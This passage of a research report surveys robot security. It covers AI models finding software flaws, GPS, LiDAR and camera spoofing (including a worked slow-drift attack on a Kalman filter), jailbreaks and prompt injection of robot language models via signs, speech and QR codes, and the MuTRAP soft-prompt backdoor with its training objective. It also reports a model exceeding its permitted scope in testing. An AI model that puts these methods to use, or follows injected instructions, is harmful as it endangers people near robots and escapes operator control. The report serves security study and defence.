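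Claude Code only helped with the protocol and didn't have to defeat any protection on the other vacuums. The security expert Bruce Schneier saw nothing new in the case, remarking in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026) that everyone already knew how insecure connected devices are. But undocumented protocols used to keep curious owners from finding such flaws. With AI help, a customer who only wants to play with a vacuum using a game controller can now run into them.

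### How well current models find flaws

The newest models have been tested on harder targets than any of these robots. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the most demanding simulated network this UK government body has built. Unlike the institute's earlier test network, Zero Energy has no planted route to a break-in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

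In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, the testers had switched off the safeguards against misuse that customers would face in the public version, and no security team was watching the network, as one would be at a well-run company. A setup error also gave the model a head start.

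*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which the model received a goal and current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

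Along the way, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, flaws the maker does not yet know about. One let an attacker run commands on a widely used database server. Another was in the script engine of a common browser, though the testers had turned off a protection that would normally contain the damage.

Assessments of the model's upper limit differ. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it is OpenAI's first model at the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model at that level can either build working zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two assessments may use different thresholds. The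 disagreement matters little for robots because so few of them are hardened.

These results apply most directly to the parts of a robot system that resemble ordinary computing. A maker's cloud service is server software, and a robot's main computer usually runs Linux. The link from that computer to the motors is much less tested. The closest test is Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulation of an industrial control system. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had done so. Cooling Tower doesn't involve a walking robot, so success there is weak evidence of whether an agent could make a humanoid fall on someone.

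Most of the robot flaws described so far didn't require this much skill. CAI found the mower's open debugging service with the models available before March 2026. Stronger models matter more for better-protected machines such as the G1, where Laflamme needed a chain of flaws that included a memory error. GPT-6 Astra has exploited memory errors in a database and a browser engine, so current models could probably produce a chain like his, at least with a specialist to handle the robot.

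### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Robot makers can use the same agents, and they have advantages over outsiders. They have the source code, which an outsider usually has to reconstruct from the compiled program. Bajaj and colleagues found that agents did poorly on compiled Windows drivers until another tool translated them into readable code, and that the agents made better guesses when the functions had meaningful names. Makers also have test robots, engineers who know what each part should do, and the chance to fix flaws before selling any robots.

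Mayoral-Vilches reports on 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. Defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only defences that kept the system running and stopped every intrusion. The contests suggest that attackers and defenders were roughly balanced on systems the defenders were free to change.

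Mayoral-Vilches also tested the Robot Immune System, which combines a firewall and other conventional protections with an AI defender. An attacking CAI agent achieved 79% of its objectives on an unprotected G1 and 14% on a protected one. On the lawnmower, the agent's success fell from 75% to 8%. The effects are large, but the results come from the company that sells the product, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs. Because the product combines several protections, the figures don't show how much the AI contributed. Closing the mower's debugging service alone would have blocked the first step of the original attack.

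Checking the agents' reports takes a lot of work. In the web application tests by Bajaj and colleagues, agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 programs and supplied a demonstration attack for each flaw. A second round of automated sorting removed half of the reports, and people who checked the rest by hand still found many false alarms. An attacker can ignore these and use whichever flaw works, but a maker has to examine every report, repair the real flaws and make sure that the repairs don't disrupt a machine that moves among people. Agents also need supervision. Gooding notes that independent tests of GPT-6 Astra found it going beyond its permitted scope, which would be a serious problem if a maker used it to test a cloud service that controls customers' robots.

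Defenders also have little time. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities with exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The analysis leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits, and AI agents can't explain most of the fall because they were still weak in 2023. But agents do make a flaw easier to exploit once it has been described publicly, as in an advisory about an unrepaired robot. In a 2024 experiment that he also cites, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions and 7% without them.

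The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes its advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. A company can do both with its own servers, but the owner of a robot vacuum, who can disconnect it or put it on a separate network, has to wait for the maker to write a patch.

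Safeguards on the leading models give defenders some extra time, because robot makers can work with a new model while its developer tries to keep criminals from misusing it. That advantage ends when a model of similar ability is released with open weights, which lets anyone download it and remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models match the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A repair that took twenty weeks, as SharkNinja's did, would use up most or all of that lead.

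AI therefore probably favours a maker that tests its robots before selling them and can update them quickly afterwards, but favours the attacker when the maker does neither. After the CAI study, Hypershell told the researchers that it was not accepting vulnerability reports, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have helped the people wearing its exoskeletons.

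## How false signals mislead the sensors of vehicles and drones

Many sensors accept signals from anyone, so some attackers need no password or software flaw. An attacker with a radio transmitter, a laser or a printed pattern can shift a vehicle's estimate of its position, hide a pedestrian from it or draw a drone towards the person it is following. But the results depend heavily on test conditions. Most published attacks on road-sign recognition failed when one team repeated them on production cars.

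### Shifting a vehicle's position

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The signals are weak when they reach the ground, and civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from. An attacker can therefore transmit stronger imitations. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that the receiver locks on to the stronger signal and the attacker controls the position it calculates.

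A careful attacker can avoid a sudden change by using a carry-off attack, in which the false signals first match the real ones and then grow stronger until the receiver follows them. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) studied this attack with a vehicle's receiver and a roadside transmitter. A standard catalogue of attacks rates it as highly unlikely because it takes knowledge and equipment. The equipment is not much of an obstacle, since *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) puts the price of a simple transmitter at $223.

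Most driverless vehicles combine satellite positions with other sensors, usually through a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the vehicle's new position from its measured motion, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (uncertainty) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement, so the filter gives the measurement more weight when the prediction is less certain. To catch bad measurements, the filter also calculates (measurement − prediction)² / (P + R). It rejects the measurement if the result exceeds a threshold, commonly 3.841, which valid measurements exceed by chance about 5% of the time.

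Suppose P is 0.2 and R is 0.8 square metres. K is then 0.2, and the filter rejects any measurement more than 1.96 metres from its prediction. An attacker wants to shift the car's apparent position 5 metres to the right, either at once or by another 0.2 metres at each update:

| Attack | False shift | Gap from prediction | Test value | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 5.0 m | 5.00 m | 25.00 (rejected) | 0 m |
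| Slow drift, update 1 | 0.2 m | 0.20 m | 0.04 | 0.04 m |
| Slow drift, update 10 | 2.0 m | 0.89 m | 0.80 | 1.29 m |
| Slow drift, update 25 | 5.0 m | 1.00 m | 0.99 | 4.20 m |

The drift stays well below the threshold because the estimate closely follows the false signal. The car now calculates that it is 4.2 metres too far right, so it steers left, out of its lane.

A second sensor makes this harder. If a LiDAR given the same weight as the satellite receiver reports the true position after every satellite update, it keeps correcting the estimate towards that position, and the gap between the estimate and the false position widens. The filter rejects the satellite position at the 16th update, when the estimate is about 1.2 metres off.

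Shen and colleagues tested a far more precise filter of this kind, from Baidu's Apollo driving software. Even the strongest possible attack usually moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres, while the error must exceed 90 centimetres for a car to leave the road and 2.4 metres for it to enter the oncoming lane. But when the filter's position estimate was uncertain, P was large and the false signal gained weight. The attacker could then increase the shift exponentially until the filter began to reject the LiDAR's readings as faulty.

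Their attack waits for such a moment. On six recorded drives, given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, it succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to move the estimate off the road and 91.3% of attempts to move it into the oncoming lane. With settings chosen in advance, the success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. The attacker also has to follow the victim and track its position precisely. The team did not test the attack on a moving car.

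Drones often have fewer sensors to check against each other. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes an attack on PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, that shifted the estimated latitude by 0.0003 degrees, about 33 metres, every three seconds without triggering the autopilot's check. In a swarm, an offset of 10 metres or less can cause collisions, because it looks like normal GPS error to the affected drone while its neighbours adjust their flight to its reported position.

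Lower alarm thresholds would catch more drift but also flag more ordinary errors. The detector in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sets its thresholds at the largest normal gap between GPS and the car's own sensors, so an attacker can avoid detection by keeping the gap below that level. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) therefore proposes comparing manoeuvres as well as distances. If the satellite positions imply a left turn while the camera shows a straight road, something is wrong. This comparison would not catch a false path that matches both the car's real movements and the road network.

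Another approach is to train the flight controller to tolerate false readings. The controller in *ARMOR* (2025) succeeded in 87% of cases under GPS attack and never crashed, while one comparison controller succeeded in 40% and crashed in 50%. Another training method reached 82% without a crash, so the improvement over the best alternative was small.

Cryptographic signatures help prevent spoofing by letting a receiver check that a navigation message came from a satellite. Europe's Galileo system broadcasts them, but they only protect receivers that can verify them, and an attacker can still jam the signal or rebroadcast genuine messages with a delay. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) calls for lightweight authentication for consumer drones, and for drones that reduce their autonomy or change their mission when they detect possible spoofing.

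### Jamming and spoofing in war

Armies have much more experience with these attacks than laboratories do. In Ukraine, both sides jam drones' radio links and satellite navigation. Spoofing also affects civilians. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards, and *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) notes a recent surge in attacks on aircraft.

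Most of this needs no AI, since a jammer only has to drown out a signal. Drone builders have responded with fibre-optic control cables and with cameras that keep tracking a target after the radio link fails. A deceptive pattern might still mislead these cameras, although radio jamming doesn't affect them. The war has shown that jamming and spoofing work in the field, but armies seldom publish how many drones they attacked or brought down, so there is no reliable success rate.

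### Ghost walls and hidden pedestrians

Older LiDARs can't distinguish the echoes of their own pulses from an attacker's laser pulses. In an injection attack, the attacker fires pulses that the sensor records as an object. For a false object to appear 20 metres ahead, a pulse has to arrive about 133 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires in that direction, so the attacker must know the scan pattern and synchronise with it. In a removal attack, rapid pulses overwrite the echoes from a real object with scattered points, and the perception software no longer detects it.

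A few false lidar points rarely look like an object. When *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) repeated earlier laser attacks against the Apollo driving software, the software detected no false obstacle, because a real car returns many more points over a wider angle. Attackers can use optimisation to search for a way to arrange the few points they control so that the neural network classifies them as an obstacle.

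Earlier laser attacks had reached vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe a laser they built to find and follow a LiDAR automatically. On a private road, they aimed it at a car approaching at up to 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away, with four runs at each of six speeds. At 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian from the detection software in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the distance it needs to brake from that speed, not counting reaction time.

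However, a person was driving, and the pedestrian stood two metres beside the lane. The test proves that a laser can stay on a fast-moving sensor, but not that a driverless car would have hit anyone. To find out whether an attack could cause a crash, the team used a self-driving test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car the size of an SUV when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when the laser was on.

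In another test, the same vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when the team projected a ghost wall in front of it. The vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Slowing down or stopping is a sensible response to unreliable sensors, and Sato and colleagues recommend slowing down as a simple fallback, but an attacker who wants to block traffic can provoke that response deliberately. Forcing a stop is also easier than hiding a pedestrian, because a few false frames may be enough to cause hard braking, while a removal attack has to work almost continuously. Such an attacker would gain less if the vehicle checked the obstacle with its cameras and radar, and pulled over if it still could not confirm whether the obstacle was real.

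Newer LiDARs are harder to mislead. Many vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats injection attacks that rely on a fixed pattern. Some also send pulses in pairs and accept only echoes with the right interval. Sato and colleagues got past the pairing check by firing laser pulses so fast that some matched the interval by chance, and by letting the laser cool whenever the LiDAR was scanning elsewhere.

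Against one such LiDAR at 60 km/h, the attack always hid the pedestrian beyond 40 metres, but only in 50% of measurements between 20 and 30 metres. At that closer range, the software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so the laser may have made no difference. Makers added these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, not for security. More elaborate pulse patterns would need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes.

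A laser can also shift a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many robots locate themselves by matching each LiDAR scan with earlier ones, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) projected a false wall that moves towards or away from the robot. The matching software ignores points that move too far between scans, so the distance the wall moves between scans has to stay just within that limit. With a limit of one metre and about ten scans a second, the attack worked best when the wall moved at 9.8 metres a second.

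In simulation, the moving wall caused errors of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a fixed wall. The team also recorded a real laser attack indoors and ran the software 100 times on each recording, rather than carrying out 100 separate attacks. Nearly 100% of these runs failed.

Two of the three programs in these tests already used inertial sensors, which measure the robot's own motion and which a laser can't affect. A second sensor is therefore not enough if the software blends its readings with the false ones. Nagata and colleagues' defence compares the two sets of readings and switches to the inertial sensors when the readings disagree. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the attacks. The robot can navigate this way only for a limited time, because small errors in measured motion add up.

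### Patterns that cameras misread

Cameras are open to a cheaper attack, because anyone can print a pattern and put it where a camera will see it. To compute an adversarial input, an attacker starts with an image x that a model f correctly labels y. A program then searches for a change d that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise over d: average over t of L( f( t(x + d) ), y ), with the size of d at most e

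L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one, and e limits how much the image may change. The letter t stands for a random change of viewing angle, lighting or distance. Without the average over t, a pattern might work in one photograph but fail as soon as the camera moves.

The program works in steps. It calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts every pixel in the harmful direction, cuts back any change beyond e and repeats. Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, can move the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, although a person would hardly notice. For a sticker or poster, attackers usually limit the area instead and choose the colours freely.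 (Written instructions aimed at a robot's language model work differently, since the camera reads them correctly.)

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later recreated three published methods for hiding stop signs and speed-limit signs and tested them on four recent car models. They drove the cars towards the altered signs from about 50 metres away at 8 km/h. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, which both hid a stop sign from the same model, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

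Lack of access to the cars' software doesn't explain the difference, because the original figures also came from attacks on models other than those used to design the patterns. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in the cars' design. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it, even when the team covered the sign for a minute.

If a car keeps the signs it recognises in memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the camera might recognise it. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding the sign throughout. The memory also makes it easier to create a false sign, because one success is enough. A 10% chance at each of ten independent moments gives a 65% chance overall.

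Other attacks also have less effect when researchers consider the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss objects over 70% of the time but did not change the vehicle's behaviour once tracking, planning and control were included. Distance also limits some attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a printed patch 20 times at each distance and angle. The patch hid people best at 1 to 1.5 metres, where a moving car would have little time to brake anyway.

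A pattern can do more when it influences a machine's movements continuously. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used patterns on a phone screen to steer a physical test vehicle that was supposed to drive straight. Changing the pattern made the vehicle turn left, go straight or turn right, and it completed the full sequence in both test environments. In one of them, the pattern for turning right changed the steering angle by an average of 10 degrees.

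Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, tested a similar idea on commercially available drones. A drone that follows a person draws a box around them in the camera image and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracking model shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. The drone's software treats this as the person moving away, so the drone flies closer. If the umbrella looks as large as the person did and the box shrinks to half its width, a drone that started 12 metres away will settle at 6 metres.

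The team made ten flights with each of three drones. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights. It came within 6 metres in 30% and never crashed. In one recorded attack, it flew forwards at 5 metres a second while descending. The two lighter drones, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir, normally follow at about 2 metres. The Neo came within half a metre in 60% of flights and the HoverAir in 80%, and the researchers counted these approaches as crashes.

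The only umbrella design that worked on these drones resembled a standing person. The team had optimised a different design to keep pulling a drone closer. That design succeeded in 100% of tests against models the researchers had full access to, but in those tests a person carried the drone and moved it as the software would have.

Optimisation also helps attackers evade defences that check whether a tracked object behaves plausibly. One such program raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the basic attack, but in only 2.8% after Xie and colleagues included the program in their optimisation. Another still raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases, but it also did so in 66.3% of cases with ordinary umbrellas, so its alarms would be of little use to an operator.

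### Attacks learned by trial and error

An attacker using a fixed pattern must still decide when to attack and how hard. With reinforcement learning, a program can learn this by trying many attacks in a simulator, receiving a score for each and gradually favouring those that score well. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program trained to push a simulated vehicle off course without setting off its attack detector. In one scenario, the detector caught only 13% to 15% of the attack. However, this method alters the vehicle's motor and steering commands rather than its sensor readings, so a real attacker would first have to break in.

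*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) describes a program that learned when to jam a simulated drone, without needing to break into it. The program still worked when the researchers added noise to its readings of the drone's state and, in a separate test, when they hid the drone's speed. Across these conditions, the drone failed after 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming, compared with 0.92 seconds for jamming at regular intervals. Both methods made the drone fail every time, so learning made the attack faster but did not make a new one possible. On real hardware, radio delays and poor aim could easily add more time than the fraction of a second saved.

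## How attacks turn the AI models that direct robots

The language models that direct some robots may follow orders from someone who has no right to give them. This can happen even when the robot's software reads everything correctly, unlike attacks that use deceptive patterns to make a camera's software misread a scene. Researchers have persuaded such models to ignore their restrictions, fed them instructions through signs and speech, and trained hidden behaviour into them. Nobody has found a reliable way to prevent these attacks within the model, so the strongest protection is a limit on the robot's movements that the model can't change.

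### From a request to a movement

*AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot asked to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it. A language model turns the request into a six-step plan that the robot can act on, and a control program then carries out the steps in order.

The program around the model usually combines the request with the maker's rules, a list of the actions the robot can perform and a description of the objects in the room. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes the plan one token at a time.

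A vision-language-action model can skip the written plan. It divides the camera image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and processes these together with the words of the instruction. It then outputs a movement, often as seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Some models divide the range of each number into 256 levels and select a level the same way they would select a word. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each level is about 0.4 millimetres. The robot moves, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

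Some robots use both kinds of model, and an attacker can target either one. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes a trial at Mercedes-Benz in which Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the work while a second model controlled a humanoid's arms and hands. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduces that second model as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model.

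Neither kind of model has a secure, separate input for orders. A well-written database program keeps commands apart from data, so a customer name that looks like a command does no harm. In a language model, the owner's request, the maker's rules and the words on a passing van can all end up in the same sequence of tokens. Developers label the pieces and train the model to give the owner's words priority, but the labels are tokens too, and training produces only a tendency, which the right text can overcome. The robot also can't ignore all the words it encounters, because some of them matter to its work. A delivery robot should heed a wet-floor sign, and a warehouse robot should stop when a stranger shouts that someone is trapped.

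### Persuading the model to drop its restrictions

In a jailbreak, the attacker talks to the model as a user would and gets it to do something its developer trained it to refuse. RoboPAIR automated this for robots in 2024. It uses a second language model to write a request, read the reply and rewrite the request until it works. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes tests of RoboPAIR on three systems. The researchers had all the code of Dolphins, a driving model, and part of the code of Jackal, a wheeled robot. They could only send prompts to the Unitree Go2 robot dog and read its answers. RoboPAIR jailbroke all three.

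Researchers have also used spoken prompts to attack the models that direct robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that the BadRobot attacks got robots to block emergency exits, locate weapons and deliberately collide with people. The attacks exploited, among other weaknesses, a mismatch between words and actions, so a robot may refuse a request aloud and still carry it out. The survey also cites Jones and colleagues, who found that jailbreak text could make common vision-language-action models produce any movement available to them, often for many steps in a row.

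A jailbreak can also lead to a conventional computer break-in. According to *39C3*, heise's report on a talk at a hacker congress, Unitree's G1 humanoid uses a ChatGPT model to turn voice commands into actions. The talk's abstract, published by the congress organiser CCC, describes how a single spoken or typed sentence led to root access on the robot's computer. The researchers say that this, combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, gave them complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. Better training against jailbreaks would make the model harder to exploit, but a model that chooses gestures and replies doesn't need root access.

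Some models have become much harder to jailbreak since RoboPAIR. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. EconoTimes notes that the company did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, the public test it released the same day. Even such a small failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying, which programs like RoboPAIR make easy. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

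Some models that control robots rarely refuse dangerous requests, so an attacker hardly needs a jailbreak. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test that Robocurve published in September. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 each controlled real two-armed robots, and the testers asked them directly to carry out five dangerous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The other 278 trials wouldn't necessarily have hurt someone, because a robot can fail at a task that its model didn't refuse, for example by dropping the knife. Still, the results suggest that models trained to refuse dangerous requests in a chat don't reliably do so when they control a machine.

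RoboHarm and Google DeepMind tested different models in different ways, so the two results can't be compared directly. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier benchmarks covered either chatbots or robot safety without an attacker. It introduces a common test for jailbreaks of robots and vehicles, with a public leaderboard, which should make such comparisons easier.

### Orders on signs and in overheard speech

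An attacker doesn't have to be a user to carry out prompt injection. Text on a sign or poster in the robot's surroundings can be enough, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026). VicOne's flyer worked this way.

A group called BT6 gave a more elaborate demonstration, called "kinetic prompt injection", at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the group used a Unitree Go2 with two versions of Google DeepMind's planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. BT6 used only the robot's own camera and microphone as inputs, and didn't break into the controller, steal a password or alter the firmware.

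In the sound experiment, people spoke near the robot. The model treated their words as part of its situation and could then choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech. In another experiment, the camera read a QR code with an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour then changed noticeably.

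BT6 describes three possible effects of such an attack. The robot may move against its task or its safety rules. It may start taking orders from the attacker instead of the operator. Or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later commands because of input it received earlier. The last is the most worrying in practice, because an operator who sees a robot misbehaving will probably try to tell it to stop.

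Antipov says in his headline that the robot attacked a person, but he gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. The demonstration is good evidence that the mechanism works on a robot people can buy, but it provides little evidence of how often it would work on a busy street. The result also depends on the software between the model and the motors. A program that required the operator to confirm any approach to a person would have blocked the QR code's instruction.

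Resistance to jailbreaks only partly protects these models. Jailbreak tests measure whether a model will carry out a disguised dangerous request, but a robot dog's owner might also ask it to find someone, run or jump, so an attacker's order to do these things is wrong because of who gave it. Attackers can also arrange the surroundings so that a harmful action seems appropriate, without giving an explicit order. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, attacks of this kind in the Shawshank benchmark succeeded 2.5 times as often as BadRobot's.

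A false warning can stop a robot just as a ghost wall can. An attacker could announce over a loudspeaker that a child is lying on the floor, and repeat this whenever the robot starts again. Teaching the model to ignore such warnings makes it more likely to ignore a real one.

### Objects that disrupt a robot's movements

Vision-language-action models are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, the computed patterns that mislead cameras. The attacker optimises the pattern to change a robot's movement instead of a label. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, computed a surface texture for a sphere and placed it in a robot's view. They designed the texture to disrupt the robot's path, its progress through the task and its individual movements together.

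In simulation and on real robots, the sphere cut the average task success of two widely studied models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%. In complex scenes, success fell almost to zero. The attacker doesn't have to touch the robot or say anything to it, and an odd-looking ball on a shelf might not arouse suspicion. But making a robot fail is easier than making it take a specific action. A failed grasp that is only a nuisance in a warehouse could be dangerous in a hospital.

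*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes DURA, an attack that uses a printed patch to push a robot towards a specific movement chosen by the attacker. Earlier attacks often needed full access to the model or produced patterns that looked strange. DURA creates the patch with an image generator and adjusts the generator's internal values instead of the pixels, which keeps the patch looking natural. A person inspecting the workplace would therefore have trouble finding the patch.

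### A backdoor in a planning model

A backdoor needs more preparation because the attacker has to interfere with training. The model then works normally until its input contains a trigger. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York presented such an attack, and a possible defence, at the robotics conference IROS in 2026.

The attack in *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) exploits a common arrangement in which robots share a large language model on a central server. To adapt the model to kitchens, for example, a developer trains a soft prompt, a short list of numbers that the program puts before each request and that the model processes as if they were words. The shared model stays unchanged, so checking it for tampering would reveal nothing.

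If F is the model, P the soft prompt and x the request, the normal plan is F(P, x). MuTRAP trains P to meet two goals:

minimise: average of L( F(P, x), y ) + average of L( F(P, x, t), y* )

Here y is the correct plan, t is a trigger, y* is the attacker's plan and L measures how far the model's plan is from the desired one. The first part keeps the robot useful, so the owner has no reason to be suspicious. The second part makes the model produce the harmful plan whenever the trigger appears.

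The attacker uses a program to search the model's vocabulary for two-token triggers that readily lead to the harmful plan. The attacker then adds each trigger to 10% of the training examples and trains the soft prompt on the mixture. The team used 5,000 examples of household tasks, and a single graphics processor is enough for the training.

The researchers tested seven openly available models with two triggers each. The harmful plan was to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand.

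| Model | Harmful steps produced, weaker trigger | Harmful steps produced, stronger trigger | Harmful steps produced without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 97.6% | 98.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-J-6B | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
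| GPT2-Large | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.1% |

The success rates include partial credit, so a plan that found and grabbed the knife but didn't cut the hand would score 67%. Even so, at the lowest rate, 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps.

An owner would have trouble noticing the backdoor from the robot's everyday work. The team ran plans from five models on six chores in a household simulator, without triggers, and average success was slightly higher after the attack. With Llama-2-7B, it rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Success on individual chores changed a lot in both directions (reading a book fell from 91.4% to 69.9% with the same model), so the attack may change how well a robot does particular chores without making it worse overall.

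Using many triggers makes a backdoor harder to find because scanners often look for a single dominant one. It also lets an attacker switch triggers or assign a different harmful plan to each. When one model contained two plans, one for cutting a hand and one for putting a cat on a hot stove, each had a 99.1% success rate. When the team used ten triggers without optimising them, unrelated words in the same position set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which would soon expose the attack. With optimised triggers, this happened 2.5% of the time.

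The researchers also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm on a wheeled base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and an artificial hand. They asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger to the request. The robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. This shows a real machine can carry out such a plan, but the team reports no success rate for repeated physical runs.

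The attacker needs access at two times. During training, they must either supply the data or control the tuning, and Al Nahian and colleagues also list the model's architecture and weights as within the attacker's reach at this stage. Once the robot is in use, the attacker can't change the model, the soft prompt or the robot, but someone still has to get a trigger into a request. A contractor who adapts robots for restaurants could meet these conditions more easily than a passer-by. The researchers could not test proprietary models, and the seven models they did test are all small by the standards of late 2026, so it is still unclear how well the attack would work on the strongest current planners.

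A backdoor in a vision-language-action model can persist after a developer fine-tunes the model for a new job, according to work cited in *VLA-Hijack* (2026), a study of deceptive patches. A company that downloads a free model and adapts it to its own robots therefore can't assume that this training has removed any backdoor.

### Filtering inputs and checking plans

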